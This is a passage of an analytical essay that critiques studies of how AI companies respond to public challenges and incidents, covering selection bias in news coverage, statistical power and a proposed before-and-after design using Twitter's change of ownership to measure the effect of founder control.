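The same organisation had built and used the system in 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with responses. Nobody knew who had built or used the system in 9 per cent of all incidents and 29 per cent of those with responses. These shares work out at about 16 responses to 433 incidents (4 per cent) where one organisation did both, compared with 14 to 90 (16 per cent) where neither the builder nor the user was known.

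These figures mostly show where people other than the system's developer or user demanded action, so they are weak evidence that powerful companies can ignore complaints. The editors used "response" very loosely. Only 5 of the 163 reports they marked as responses were official statements from a developer or user of the system. Others recorded what parents, police or legislators did, for example after pupils at a New Jersey school circulated fake nude images of their classmates. An unknown developer also cannot issue a statement.

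The paper also suggests, tentatively, that companies respond better to organisations than to individual users. Microsoft published a blog post after its Tay chatbot posted racist messages in 2016, but it opened an investigation within a month when a later product harmed an organisation. These are only two incidents, however, and Microsoft's policies could have changed between them.

### The missing measure of concentrated control

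None of these four studies recorded who controlled the institutions that people challenged. Pi and colleagues place a city government, a start-up and Google in the same position "above" their challengers, and at least 16 of their 43 cases concern public bodies. Richards and colleagues identify "Big Tech" companies from a list of 16 names, but it includes both Meta, where one founder has most of the votes, and Microsoft, where no one has a majority.

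Nine of the 43 cases targeted frontier developers or the generative AI industry. By the count used above, four of the nine had a substantive outcome, compared with 26 of the other 34. The gap is large, but two more substantive outcomes would have brought the figure to six of nine, close to the average for the whole study, and three of the five cases without one were still unresolved. A frontier developer can also be large and rich without one person controlling it, so these cases were not necessarily challenges to concentrated control.

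Google's two founders held most of its shareholder votes both when it gave up Project Maven and when it kept Project Nimbus, so their voting power alone cannot explain the different results.

Relying on publicised cases can also make challenges look more successful than they are. Suppose people make 1,000 challenges and 100 succeed. If journalists cover half of the successes and one in twenty of the failures, the news will include 50 successes and 45 failures, and the success rate will appear to be about 53 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

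Suppose that challenges to founder-controlled companies succeed just as often as challenges to other companies, but reporters follow famous founders closely and cover one in ten of the failures. The news will then contain 50 successes and 90 failures, a success rate of 36 per cent. Founder control would seem to make challenges harder even though it had no effect.

### A comparison that could measure it

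A better study would start with a complete list of challenges, such as every complaint to a regulator over several years, including those nobody wrote about. Researchers would record the founder's share of the votes at the time of each complaint and whether the board could dismiss the chief executive. Other researchers, who did not know who controlled each company, would judge how many of the four steps each challenge passed. The study would also need to compare similar demands on companies of similar size, because a large company can afford more lawyers whoever controls it.

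Testing whether founder control makes challenges less likely to succeed would take far more than 43 cases. Suppose 30 per cent of challenges succeed at companies with dispersed control and 20 per cent at founder-controlled ones. Researchers would need about 290 challenges to each type of company to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

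They could also study a company before and after its control changed. Twitter had many shareholders and one vote per share until Musk bought it in October 2022. If the success rate of challenges fell from 30 to 15 per cent at Twitter, and from 30 to 25 per cent at similar platforms over the same period, the estimated effect of the change would be

(15 − 30) − (25 − 30) = −10 percentage points.

Even this estimate would need careful interpretation, because Musk also dismissed much of the staff and some critics may have stopped making demands they expected him to reject.

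Finance researchers have measured the effects of concentrated control on other outcomes. In 2009 Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie studied US companies with dual-class shares, measuring control by the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the stock. Companies with a wider gap paid their chief executives more and were more likely to make acquisitions that lost shareholders money. A study of AI companies could use the same measure to examine how control affects their responses to regulators, employees and residents.
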